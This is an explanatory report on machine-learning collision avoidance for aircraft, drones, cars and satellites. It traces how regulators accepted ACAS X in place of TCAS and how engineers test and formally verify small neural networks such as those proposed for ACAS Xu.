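# Trust, transparency and assurance for machine-learning collision avoidance under different degrees of human control

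## What does a learned collision avoidance system do, and what is left to the person?

A collision avoidance system detects an impending collision and advises or performs a manoeuvre to prevent it. Such systems have been common on airliners since the mid-1990s, and engineers have since built versions for drones, cars, ships and satellites. In aviation they are the last of several layers of protection. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier layers: airspace rules put eastbound and westbound traffic at different altitudes, and air traffic controllers or pilots keep aircraft apart as they fly. The collision avoidance system is needed when these layers have failed, mostly in the final minute before an impact.

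Engineers wrote the early collision avoidance systems as explicit rules. In some newer ones, part of the software learns its behaviour from data or simulated practice instead. This changes what a developer has to prove before anyone relies on the system, and what the people around it need to know about how it works. Both depend on how much the system leaves to a person. The same software can advise a pilot, act while someone watches, or fly with nobody able to step in.

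### One encounter in four steps

Every collision avoidance system has to detect a threat, track it, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues apply much the same sequence, known in robotics as "sense-understand-decide-act", to self-driving cars.

*Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-only collision avoidance system for drones too small to carry the radar and transponders of larger aircraft. In the fastest flight tests, the gap between the drone and the approaching aircraft (the "intruder") shrank by 40 metres every second, or 144 km/h.

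To detect other aircraft, an onboard computer processes video from two cameras eight times a second, so at that closing speed the gap shrinks by five metres between updates. One neural network aligns successive frames to cancel out the drone's own motion. A second marks possible aircraft and estimates their distance, and a third checks each mark and discards those that are not aircraft.

**Tracking.** A mark in an image does not show where the intruder is heading, so the software converts it into a position in space and feeds it to a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines noisy measurements into a running estimate of position and speed. Kapoor and colleagues used separate filters for direction and distance because the network's distance estimates were noisier and made the direction estimate worse when both went into a single filter.

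**Choosing.** The system chooses a manoeuvre using conventional mathematics. A controller based on a control barrier function checks whether the drone's planned path would bring it too close to the intruder and, if so, calculates a change of speed and heading that keeps the two apart. The method comes with a proof that the drone will stay outside a minimum distance, assuming that the intruder holds a constant velocity and does not react to the drone. More importantly, the controller acts only while the vision networks are supplying the intruder's position, so if the detector misses an aircraft, the drone makes no avoidance manoeuvre.

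**Carrying out.** The drone's autopilot flies the modified command, and the loop starts again.

An airliner goes through the same steps with different equipment. It detects other aircraft mainly through their transponders, which reply by radio with identity and altitude, and its software selects from a short list of climbs and descents. The system then issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "descend", and the pilot carries out the last step by flying it. The designers of TCAS, the system that regulators currently require on large aircraft, assumed that the pilot would take five seconds to respond.

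### Where learning enters

ViSafe uses machine learning almost entirely in its first step, where a camera detector trained on labelled images looks for aircraft. The detector can miss an aircraft or report one that is not there. The later steps are ordinary software, which an engineer can analyse with the usual methods, taking the detector's output as given.

A learned system can also choose the manoeuvre. In reinforcement learning, a program controls a simulated vehicle, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts itself over many attempts until it scores well. The result is a policy, a function that takes the current situation and outputs an action. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a policy for the Crazyflie, a very small drone, in an arena where some obstacles fly straight at it. The training penalised the drone for entering the safety margin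 around an obstacle, or for being within half a second of doing so. It also varied drag, thrust and command delays at random, so that the policy would still work on a real drone whose physics differed from the simulator's.

The penalties alone did not keep the policy safe. Under a standard training algorithm, the policy traded safety for a higher score, because an optimiser will accept a penalty if the reward elsewhere is high enough. The paper's modified algorithm kept violations low and still scored comparably.

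The Crazyflie policy still sends its commands to a conventional controller. The drone policy in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) issues low-level flight commands directly, with no separate mapping module or controller. In simulation it beat other methods on safety, stability and average speed. But its failures are harder to investigate, because a single network has no intermediate result to inspect. With ViSafe, an engineer can check after a near miss whether the detector missed the intruder or the controller responded badly. Troubitsyna and colleagues likewise expect modular designs to be easier to explain than "black box" ones.

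Work on crewed aircraft has also begun, at least at the concept stage. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came out of Turkish Aerospace's artificial intelligence projects for its Hürjet jet trainer and used the company's own simulation of the aircraft.

### A computed table is not a learned model

The core of the airliner version of ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, is a table of numbers that no neural network produced. Even so, discussions of learned collision avoidance often include ACAS X. *Machine Learning and Cognitive Ergonomics in Air Traffic Management* (Kistan, Gardi and Sabatini, 2018), for example, mentions the airliner version while discussing whether anyone can trust a neural network that might respond differently each time to the same scenario.

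To make the table, designers divide all possible encounters into a grid of situations. They specify how likely each situation is to lead to any other, given what the pilot and the intruder might do, and they assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert. A computer then uses dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to work backwards from the moment of collision and score every action in every situation. This method uses no training examples or trial and error, and repeating the calculation with the same inputs gives the same table.

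In flight, the system looks up the scores and selects the action with the highest one. Since sensors are imperfect, it does this for several possible situations at once:

a* = arg max over a of Σᵢ b(sᵢ) Q(sᵢ, a)

Here Q(sᵢ, a) is the table's score for action a in situation sᵢ, b(sᵢ) is that situation's weight, and a* is the chosen action.

Machine learning was introduced because the table of scores for one version grew too large. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) worked on the horizontal manoeuvres of ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. The table described each encounter by seven quantities, including distance, relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. It held scores for five possible advisories at each of 120 million points and took up more than 2 GB, whereas older certified avionics required less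 than about 120 MB. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage needed to 2.4 MB.

The network only approximates the table's scores. In many situations the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. The network matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time when it was trained simply to minimise average squared error. Putting a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking raised agreement to 90–94%.

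The network is not always wrong when it disagrees with the table. In simulated encounters, the final network did better than the table on most measures, which Julian and colleagues attribute to its smoother behaviour between grid points. But because the network differs from the table, evidence that the table is safe does not apply to the network without further checks.

### Three roles for the person

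How much those checks have to cover depends partly on who can catch an error. There are three possibilities:

- **Human decides:** the system informs or recommends, and a person chooses and carries out the manoeuvre.
- **Human supervises:** the system chooses and carries out the manoeuvre while a person watches and can override it.
- **No human in time:** the system acts and nobody is present, or nobody can react before the outcome is settled.

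The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes similar distinctions when it classifies AI applications. It has proposed extending its guidance to operations where the user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

These roles depend on the situation more than on the product. If a drone's remote pilot approves each avoidance manoeuvre before the drone makes it, the pilot decides. If the pilot lets the same drone manoeuvre by itself and watches the screen, the pilot supervises. If the radio link then drops, no human can intervene in time, even though the software has not changed, and any safety argument that relied on the pilot to catch mistakes no longer applies. The same is true when the link works but an intruder appears too late for the pilot to respond.

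The first role can also be narrower than its name suggests. An airline pilot who receives a resolution advisory chooses whether to fly it, but procedures give the advisory priority over a controller's instructions, so in practice the pilot's task is mostly to comply quickly and correctly.

### How much time there is

In aviation, a resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, according to the FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022). An earlier alert, 20 to 48 seconds before that point, tells the crew to get ready and look for the other aircraft. The UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that these thresholds are based on time rather than distance and are larger at higher altitudes. TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, which leaves 10 to 30 seconds for the manoeuvre itself. A trained pilot can follow a simple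 instruction in that time but would hardly have time to work out an alternative.

For other vehicles, speed and distance give a rough idea. The following are illustrations, not measured reaction times.

| Encounter | Closing speed | Time until they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone and intruder, first detected 200 m apart | 144 km/h | 5 seconds |
| Two cars head-on, each at 50 km/h, 100 m apart | 100 km/h | 3.6 seconds |
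| Two ships head-on, each at 15 knots, 6 nautical miles apart | 30 knots | 12 minutes |

The response delay that TCAS allows a pilot would use up all of the drone's five seconds. On the road, even the computer's own delay can determine whether vehicles collide. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared controllers on scaled-down vehicles. In head-on encounters, a conventional controller, which had to solve an optimisation problem repeatedly as it drove, avoided 10% of collisions, which the paper attributes to computing time. A policy trained on racing overtakes avoided 30%, and one trained with oncoming vehicles avoided 60%. None of these results would be acceptable on a public road, but they suggest that a supervisor can contribute little when even a computer can be too slow.

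Ships leave time for a person to decide, although a large vessel's slow response to the helm uses up part of those 12 minutes. Satellites can pass each other at several kilometres per second, too fast for anyone to react during the encounter. Operators instead work from predicted orbits, often days ahead, so a person could in principle review every manoeuvre, but the number of manoeuvres makes this difficult. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, reports that large constellations such as Starlink increasingly rely on automated workflows to assess close approaches and avoid collisions.

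### Proof, explanation and trust

**Assurance** is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. For aircraft, much of the evidence concerns near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of such an event with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means the system cuts the risk to a tenth.

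Learned components need an additional kind of evidence, because the usual checks of software against written requirements do not cover behaviour learned from data. EASA calls this learning assurance. It applies to the data, the training and the testing, and has to show that the model performs adequately on inputs that were not used in training. Learning assurance is not enough by itself because, as Troubitsyna and colleagues point out, safety is a property of the whole system. A detector's miss rate measures its performance, but how dangerous a miss is depends on what else could catch it.

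**Certification** is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the applicable requirements. ViSafe's roughly 80 hours of flight testing are evidence for assurance, but an authority would have to judge that evidence against those requirements to certify the system.

**Transparency** means showing what a system senses, what it plans to do, and what it can and cannot do. A display that shows the intruder's position and the coming manoeuvre is transparent, even if it gives no reasons. EASA defines **explainability** as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system arrives at its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. End users need operational explainability, in a form that fits the task at hand. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need development explainability, and can spend weeks studying the explanations.

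One behavior of ACAS X shows why engineers and pilots differ as audiences. Katz and colleagues plot a simplified version of its logic for two aircraft flying level at almost the same altitude. At first the best action is to issue no advisory, because it is still unclear which aircraft will end up higher, and waiting is better than guessing. An engineer can see this in the plot and check that it makes sense, but a pilot watching an intruder approach at the same altitude simply receives no advisory.

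A collision avoidance system can be safe without being easy to explain, and readable rules can still have weaknesses. Regulators accepted ACAS X after long testing in simulation and in flight, although no entry in its table includes a reason that a pilot could read. TCAS uses rules that a specialist can follow line by line, and Katz and colleagues report that it has greatly reduced the risk of collision. Yet in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues count the logic's poor handling of behaviour outside its assumptions as a factor.

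**Calibrated trust** is reliance that matches a system's actual reliability. It belongs to the person, so a developer cannot build it directly into the software. EASA warns in a 2026 discussion paper that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's output. Frequent unnecessary alerts, for example, can lead pilots to doubt a correct alert when it matters. A convincing explanation can have the opposite effect, raising a person's trust without making the system more reliable.

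## How did regulators come to accept a computer-optimised avoidance system?

ACAS X is aviation's closest precedent for a learned collision avoidance system. Regulators accepted it even though its advice comes from a computed table instead of hand-written rules. Some of the evidence that persuaded them could also be collected for a neural network, but some depended on the logic being a fixed table.

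### TCAS and its rules

Mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed a total of 226 people and led to TCAS. Congress then required large aircraft to carry a system that works independently of air traffic control (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

The TCAS logic extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that achieves the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the better direction is down. Limiting or stopping the climb would not achieve this, but descending at 1,500 ft per minute would, so TCAS tells the pilot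 to "descend" without using the stronger option of 2,500 ft per minute.

The complete logic is much harder to follow because engineers added many rules for noisy sensors, several intruders at once, and strengthening or reversing an advisory. Changing one rule can affect alerts and collision risk in ways that are hard to predict, so even small updates need extensive analysis.

Version 7.0 had two weaknesses. It sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft did not comply, which was a factor in the Überlingen collision. Pilots also misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust", and some climbed faster when they should have slowed their climb. The trade magazine FlightGlobal reported a European analysis that put the combined risk at one mid-air collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. Version 7.1 corrected the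 reversal logic and changed the instruction to "level off, level off".

TCAS also alerted too often. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, just over half of the resolution advisories recorded in the United States over several years involved aircraft flying normally in visual conditions, 500 ft apart vertically. The problem would get worse as traffic grew denser.

### How the computer fills in the table

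The designers of ACAS X started from a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts. For the version that gives climbs and descents, they are:

- **States.** Five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
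- **Actions.** *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot need do nothing.
- **Transition model.** The probabilities of moving from one state to another assume that the intruder speeds up or slows down at random, and that the pilot has the same chance of starting to respond in each second. A quick response is therefore the most likely, but a long delay remains possible.
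- **Costs.** Besides the large penalty for a collision and the small one for an alert, there are small penalties for strengthening or reversing an advisory.

The backward calculation uses these four parts. If J₀(s) is the cost of ending in state s, the lowest expected cost with k steps left is:

Jₖ(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The table stores the quantity in brackets for every action. The score the system looks up in flight is this quantity with its sign reversed, so the action with the highest score has the lowest expected cost.

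A made-up example shows how penalties affect the advice. Suppose a near mid-air collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10. In one state, the chance of a near mid-air collision is 30% with no advisory and 2% after a "climb" advisory. The expected penalty is 300 with no advisory and 10 + 20 = 30 with one, so the system advises a climb. In another state, the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%. The expected penalty is then 5 with no advisory and 10 + 1 = 11 with one, so the system issues none. If the designers raise the penalty for an advisory, the system will alert less often, but the risk of a near mid-air collision will rise.

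Kochenderfer and colleagues say the real problem has up to 10 million states. An ordinary desktop computer took about 10 minutes to produce the table, which was about 300 MB.

The table also depends on how pilots are assumed to respond. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the table gives no advisory in the last five seconds, because it would come too late to help. If the model allows faster responses, later advisories become worthwhile. A table computed for pilots may therefore not suit an aircraft that manoeuvres by itself.

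ACAS X still uses some hand-written logic. During the lookup, it adds penalties that discourage descents near the ground and keep two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. One aircraft chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". TCAS coordinates aircraft in the same way, so the two systems can work together.

### Measuring the risk

To find a system's risk ratio, engineers need the probability of a near mid-air collision in an encounter with and without the system. These events are too rare to count in normal flying, so engineers simulate them using an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. To build this model, they extract encounters from radar recordings and fit two linked probability models. One generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other moves the aircraft forward step by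 step. The data have grown from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites for an early model to 427,367 at 134 sites for a later one (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008).

Even in simulation, most encounters end safely. Engineers therefore generate dangerous ones more often than they really occur, and correct for this afterwards. If p(x) is the real probability of encounter x and q(x) is the probability used to generate it, the estimate from N simulated encounters is:

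P(near mid-air collision) ≈ (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · I(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if encounter i ends in a near mid-air collision and 0 if it does not.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used this method on 500,000 encounters. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of them ended in a near mid-air collision. The table applies their risk ratios for version 7.1 to that figure.

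| Equipment and response | Risk ratio | Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters | Risk divided by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aircraft has TCAS | 1 | 300 | 1 |
| One aircraft has TCAS and its pilot responds | 0.123 | 37 | 8 |
| Both have TCAS, but one pilot ignores it | 0.096 | 29 | 10 |
| Both have TCAS and both pilots respond | 0.016 | 5 | 62 |

Most of the benefit of equipping the second aircraft disappears if its pilot does not respond, so the risk ratio depends on both the equipment and the pilots.

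A system can have a low risk ratio and still cause accidents. Espindle and colleagues separated near mid-air collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those that happened only because of TCAS. The second group made up about a fifth of the total when both pilots responded, and 44% when one pilot ignored the advisory.

The results also depend on the encounter model. In the American model, 60–75% of aircraft were flying level, compared with 35–55% in an older European model. TCAS has more difficulty predicting the altitude of a climbing or descending aircraft. With the European model, the risk ratio for one equipped aircraft was 0.221, so TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 8. A risk ratio therefore means little without a description of the traffic used to calculate it, and this will also be true of any learned system tested in simulation.

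### The evidence for ACAS X

The ACAS X team tested each version of the logic on more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, and on simulated encounters from the new American model. They then adjusted the penalties and other settings and ran the tests again. Katz and colleagues say this tuning took 15 months.

By 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues had reported that ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. It did worse when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. There it issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third, because the designers had not included these approaches in the model used to optimise its table. The ACAS X family now includes a separate extension, ACAS Xo, for such operations.

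Random encounters can miss unusual failures, so engineers also deliberately tested difficult cases. For an earlier TCAS update, Chludzinski (1999) analysed about two million simulated encounters with manoeuvres timed to create the worst situations for the system. The ACAS X team also ran stress tests of this kind. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, to search for the most likely ways ACAS X could fail, although the system on the aircraft contained no machine learning.

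Flight tests let the ACAS Xa team check that the simulations matched reality, hear from pilots about the alerts, and find several performance problems. In two major campaigns, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, always keeping the aircraft a safe distance apart. That is far too few encounters to measure a risk ratio, because even without any collision avoidance system, 279 random encounters from the American model would produce fewer than one near mid-air collision on average.

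In the last stage, line pilots flew airline-type operations with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, in unscripted traffic. This evaluation led to changes in the earlier "traffic" alert and in the software that tracks other aircraft, even though the system had already gone through years of simulation.

### Standards, approval and monitoring

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe develop the technical standards for collision avoidance systems. Regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and controllers take part. The design team regularly presented the ACAS X logic and its test results for discussion, and other organisations often ran their own evaluations. RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

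The resulting standard contains the logic as computer code, the performance a unit must achieve and the tests it must pass. An authority such as the FAA then issues an order telling manufacturers how to comply. Each manufacturer must show that its unit meets the order, and needs a further approval to install it on a particular type of aircraft. Separate guidance covers training and procedures for pilots and controllers.

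Because every manufacturer uses the same table, evidence about the logic applies to all of their products. If each company trained its own neural network, every network would need separate evidence.

Checks continue after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a report by radio. According to Olszta, the FAA collects these reports through its radars and sends them to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which removes identifying details before analysing them. Such monitoring helped confirm the weaknesses in TCAS version 7.0 and showed the ACAS X designers where TCAS alerted unnecessarily.

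### Who needed to understand it?

Engineers and regulators needed development explainability, and they had a great deal of it. They could read the assumptions and costs, look up any entry in the table, and plot the best action across a range of situations. In one such plot from Kochenderfer and colleagues, the system advises an aircraft that is already climbing to climb, even though it is below the intruder. The aircraft has too little time to stop climbing and pass underneath, though the advice looks like a mistake at first. The deliberate delay when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

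Pilots received much less explanation. ACAS Xa gives them the same kind of short spoken instruction as TCAS and a range of vertical speeds to fly, without explaining why. Cam Morast, a product manager at the TCAS manufacturer ACSS, said in AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) that the standards intentionally keep the system similar for pilots to limit the need for new training. Regulators and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, publish guides for pilots who want to know more.

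The designers protected pilots' trust mainly through the system's behaviour. They tried to reduce unnecessary alerts, as well as advisories that reverse direction or send an aircraft through the intruder's altitude, since both kinds of advisory can confuse pilots. In one simulated encounter, two aircraft intended to level off 500 ft apart. TCAS told the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed this to a climb two seconds later, and then called for a level-off. ACAS X waited and gave one advisory, "do not descend", and the pilot probably did not intend to descend.

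### What the precedent leaves open

The table does not change until someone installs a new version, and anyone with access can see exactly which values it contains. A neural network is also fixed once training ends, but its numbers do not correspond to individual situations as the table's values do, so the networks proposed for ACAS Xu need other methods of checking. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying systems with machine learning will require new regulatory processes.

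In an airliner, the pilot normally carries out the manoeuvre. The published risk ratios assume that the pilot responds in a certain way, and pilots have information that the table lacks, such as what they can see outside. Regulators accepted ACAS Xa as an adviser, but that does not show that the same logic would be safe if it controlled the aircraft.

ACAS Xa also has no record in regular service yet. EASA worked with the FAA and Eurocontrol on rules that allow aeroplanes to carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. AIN reported in June 2026 that operators could use ACAS Xa in European airspace but that nobody had deployed it. In the United States, the requirement applies only to completely new aircraft types, and Morast does not expect ACAS Xa to be in use before 2035 to 2040 unless Congress intervenes.

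### The Washington collision and ACAS Xr

Congress has considered doing so because a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blamed failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

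TCAS worked as designed, but the aircraft collided below the altitude at which the system stops giving resolution advisories. The designers had raised the low-altitude limit for alerts after early trials with line pilots. Such limits keep the system from disturbing pilots close to the ground, but they also remove its protection there.

ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and other rotorcraft, could help even if that limit stayed the same. In simulations described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a developmental version on the helicopter reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50%. This supports finishing the system, but ACAS Xa needed a wider range of evidence before it was accepted.

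The NTSB recommended that the FAA require the appropriate version of ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts at lower altitudes. The NTSB wants all rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports to carry ACAS Xr once the standard for it is published. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, this was the first time the NTSB had recommended making ACAS X mandatory.

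These recommendations do not bind anyone until the FAA or Congress acts on them. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would have the FAA write an action plan for ACAS X. The House passed the ALERT Act, which would send the question of wider ACAS Xa requirements to a rulemaking committee. The NTSB objected that the ALERT Act did not fully carry out the board's recommendation on lower alert altitudes. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that lawmakers left for their August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final version. ACSS plans to certify its ACAS Xr equipment around 2029.

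## What can be shown about a neural network that chooses the manoeuvre?

Developers of aircraft software normally trace each requirement to the code that implements it, then test the result. A neural network has no such code, and testing alone cannot show that dangerous failures are rare enough. Engineers have therefore turned to mathematical proofs about a network's outputs and to closer control of the data used to train and test it. Both methods work on small collision avoidance networks and have exposed problems.

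### Why the usual software evidence falls short

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a developer links every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. A reviewer can also follow the links backwards to find code that serves no requirement. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why this method doesn't work for machine learning. A network's behaviour comes from its parameters, often millions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. No single parameter implements a requirement, and nobody can isolate the effect of one parameter on the output.

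Some requirements are hard to write. Nobody can describe in words every way a runway might look to a camera, as Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), so developers use a large set of images and hope that it covers what the written requirement leaves out. This is less of a problem for a network like the one for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are seven well-defined quantities.

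Another standard check measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, because untested code may do something nobody intended. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) says that this measure fails for neural networks. A few tests can reach 100% coverage of a network, because nearly every input passes through the same arithmetic. Full coverage therefore does not show whether training introduced unintended behaviour or the training data left something out.

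### How much testing would be enough?

For failures with catastrophic effects, aircraft designers have to show a rate below one per billion flight hours. Suppose engineers want to show this by flying alone, with 95% confidence. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The test has to be long enough that a system with a failure rate of exactly one per billion hours would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives:

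T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete the required 3 billion hours. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would restart the count, because the network could behave differently with its new parameters.

The targets for less severe failures are looser but still demanding. To show a rate below one per ten million hours, the same fleet would have to fly for more than three years without a failure. Simulation is much faster, but its results hold only for the simulated traffic.

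### The ACAS Xu networks

Most research on proving properties of collision avoidance networks uses the networks that Julian and colleagues trained to replace the ACAS Xu table. Their single large network compressed a table of more than 2 GB to 2.4 MB. That table had already been thinned out to 1/180 of its original size.

That network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, which was too slow for older avionics. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Together they need about as much storage as the single network, but only one runs at a time, so they are slightly faster than the table.

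In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had about 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. This was partly because a penalty in the table made the scores jump between neighbouring situations, and networks reproduce such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the network's output. After this and one other change, the networks had about as many near mid-air collisions as the table, but reversed the direction of their advisories slightly more often. Julian and colleagues add that simulating even millions of situations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

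### Proving a property of one decision

A verifier is a program that checks a statement about every possible input in a range, including all those that no test has tried. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give an example of such a statement from earlier work: if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must command a turn. Written formally, this is:

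for every x in X: max over turns a of Q(x, a) > Q(x, clear of conflict)

Here Q(x, a) is the network's score for advisory a in situation x, and the highest score wins. X is the set of situations that count as "directly ahead and flying towards". An engineer could define it as:

X = { x : ρ ≤ r, |θ| ≤ ε, |ψ| ≥ π − ε }

where ρ is the distance to the intruder, θ is its direction measured from the aircraft's nose, and ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's. The engineer chooses the limits r and ε, and the speeds can take any value in the permitted range.

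The verifier searches X for a counterexample, a situation where "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as every turn. If it finds one, it returns that situation. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

This is possible because the networks are built from simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is not ("off"). Once the verifier assumes which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. But each network in the version that Bak and Tran studied has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations, too many to try one by one. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that avoids trying them all by splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. The ACAS Xu networks were its case study. Marabou is a later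 tool of the same kind.

A made-up network with two units shows how this works. Its only input is the distance d to an oncoming intruder, between 0 and 2 km. Its output m is the score for turning minus the score for doing nothing:

m = max(0, 2 − d) − 2 × max(0, d − 1)

The property is that m is always above zero. Up to 1 km the second unit is off, so m = 2 − d, which is at least 1. Beyond 1 km both units are on and m = 4 − 3d, which drops below zero after 1.33 km. The verifier might return d = 1.5 km as a counterexample, where m is −0.5. Tests at 0.5, 1 and 1.25 km would all have passed. If the engineer limits the property to distances up to 1.2 km, the verifier proves it for every distance in that range.

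### What the verifiers found

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. Cofer reports that the network always turned its own aircraft away from the intruder when the two flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But Marabou showed that a second property did not hold, because the aircraft did not turn away when an approaching intruder had reached a set minimum distance.

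A counterexample like this identifies a dangerous situation but doesn't show how often it occurs. The engineers can retrain the network or add a runtime monitor that switches to a conventional planner, as Collins did in a separate demonstration. If they retrain the network, they also have to recheck the first property, because training changes parameters that affect both properties.

Collins also worked with EASA on a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which published its report in April 2023. Its network estimated the remaining useful life of equipment and had nothing to do with avoiding collisions, but it let the two organisations try out formal proofs against EASA's objectives for learned components. They checked three kinds of property:

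- **Stability:** a small change around a known input does not cause a large change in the output.
- **Robustness:** the network still behaves acceptably with abnormal inputs, such as those near the edge of its declared conditions.
- **Monotonicity:** the output moves in the expected direction. More wear, for example, should never increase the predicted life.

Stability is harder to require of a network that chooses between advisories. If it advises "left" in some situations and "right" in others, there must be a boundary where a tiny change in the input switches the advisory. An engineer can prove that the advisory is stable away from this boundary, but must also show that either advisory is safe near it.

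Formal proofs are practical only for fairly small networks. Durand and colleagues describe formal verifiers as slow and too limited for the large networks used in real aerospace applications. Cofer is more optimistic about ACAS Xu because it has few inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. He thinks engineers may be able to show that such a network has no unintended behaviour, but he expects this to remain difficult for vision networks.

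### Why safe decisions do not add up to a safe encounter

The networks issue a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes the situation the next one must handle. Suppose the property to be satisfied is that the network must command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. If the network alternates every second between left and right turns of 3 degrees per second, each decision satisfies the property, but the aircraft flies almost straight towards the intruder.

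To prove an encounter safe, engineers have to analyse the network together with the movement of both aircraft, which is called closed-loop verification. Bak and Tran did this for the 45 ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from a collision. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and previous advisory. For each group, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to check whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. It repeated this until no earlier situation was possible. If it instead reached a starting point where the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 10 nautical miles, it had found a path to a collision.

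Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of situations finite. They then replayed each path on the original networks without rounding, to make sure the rounding had not caused the collision.

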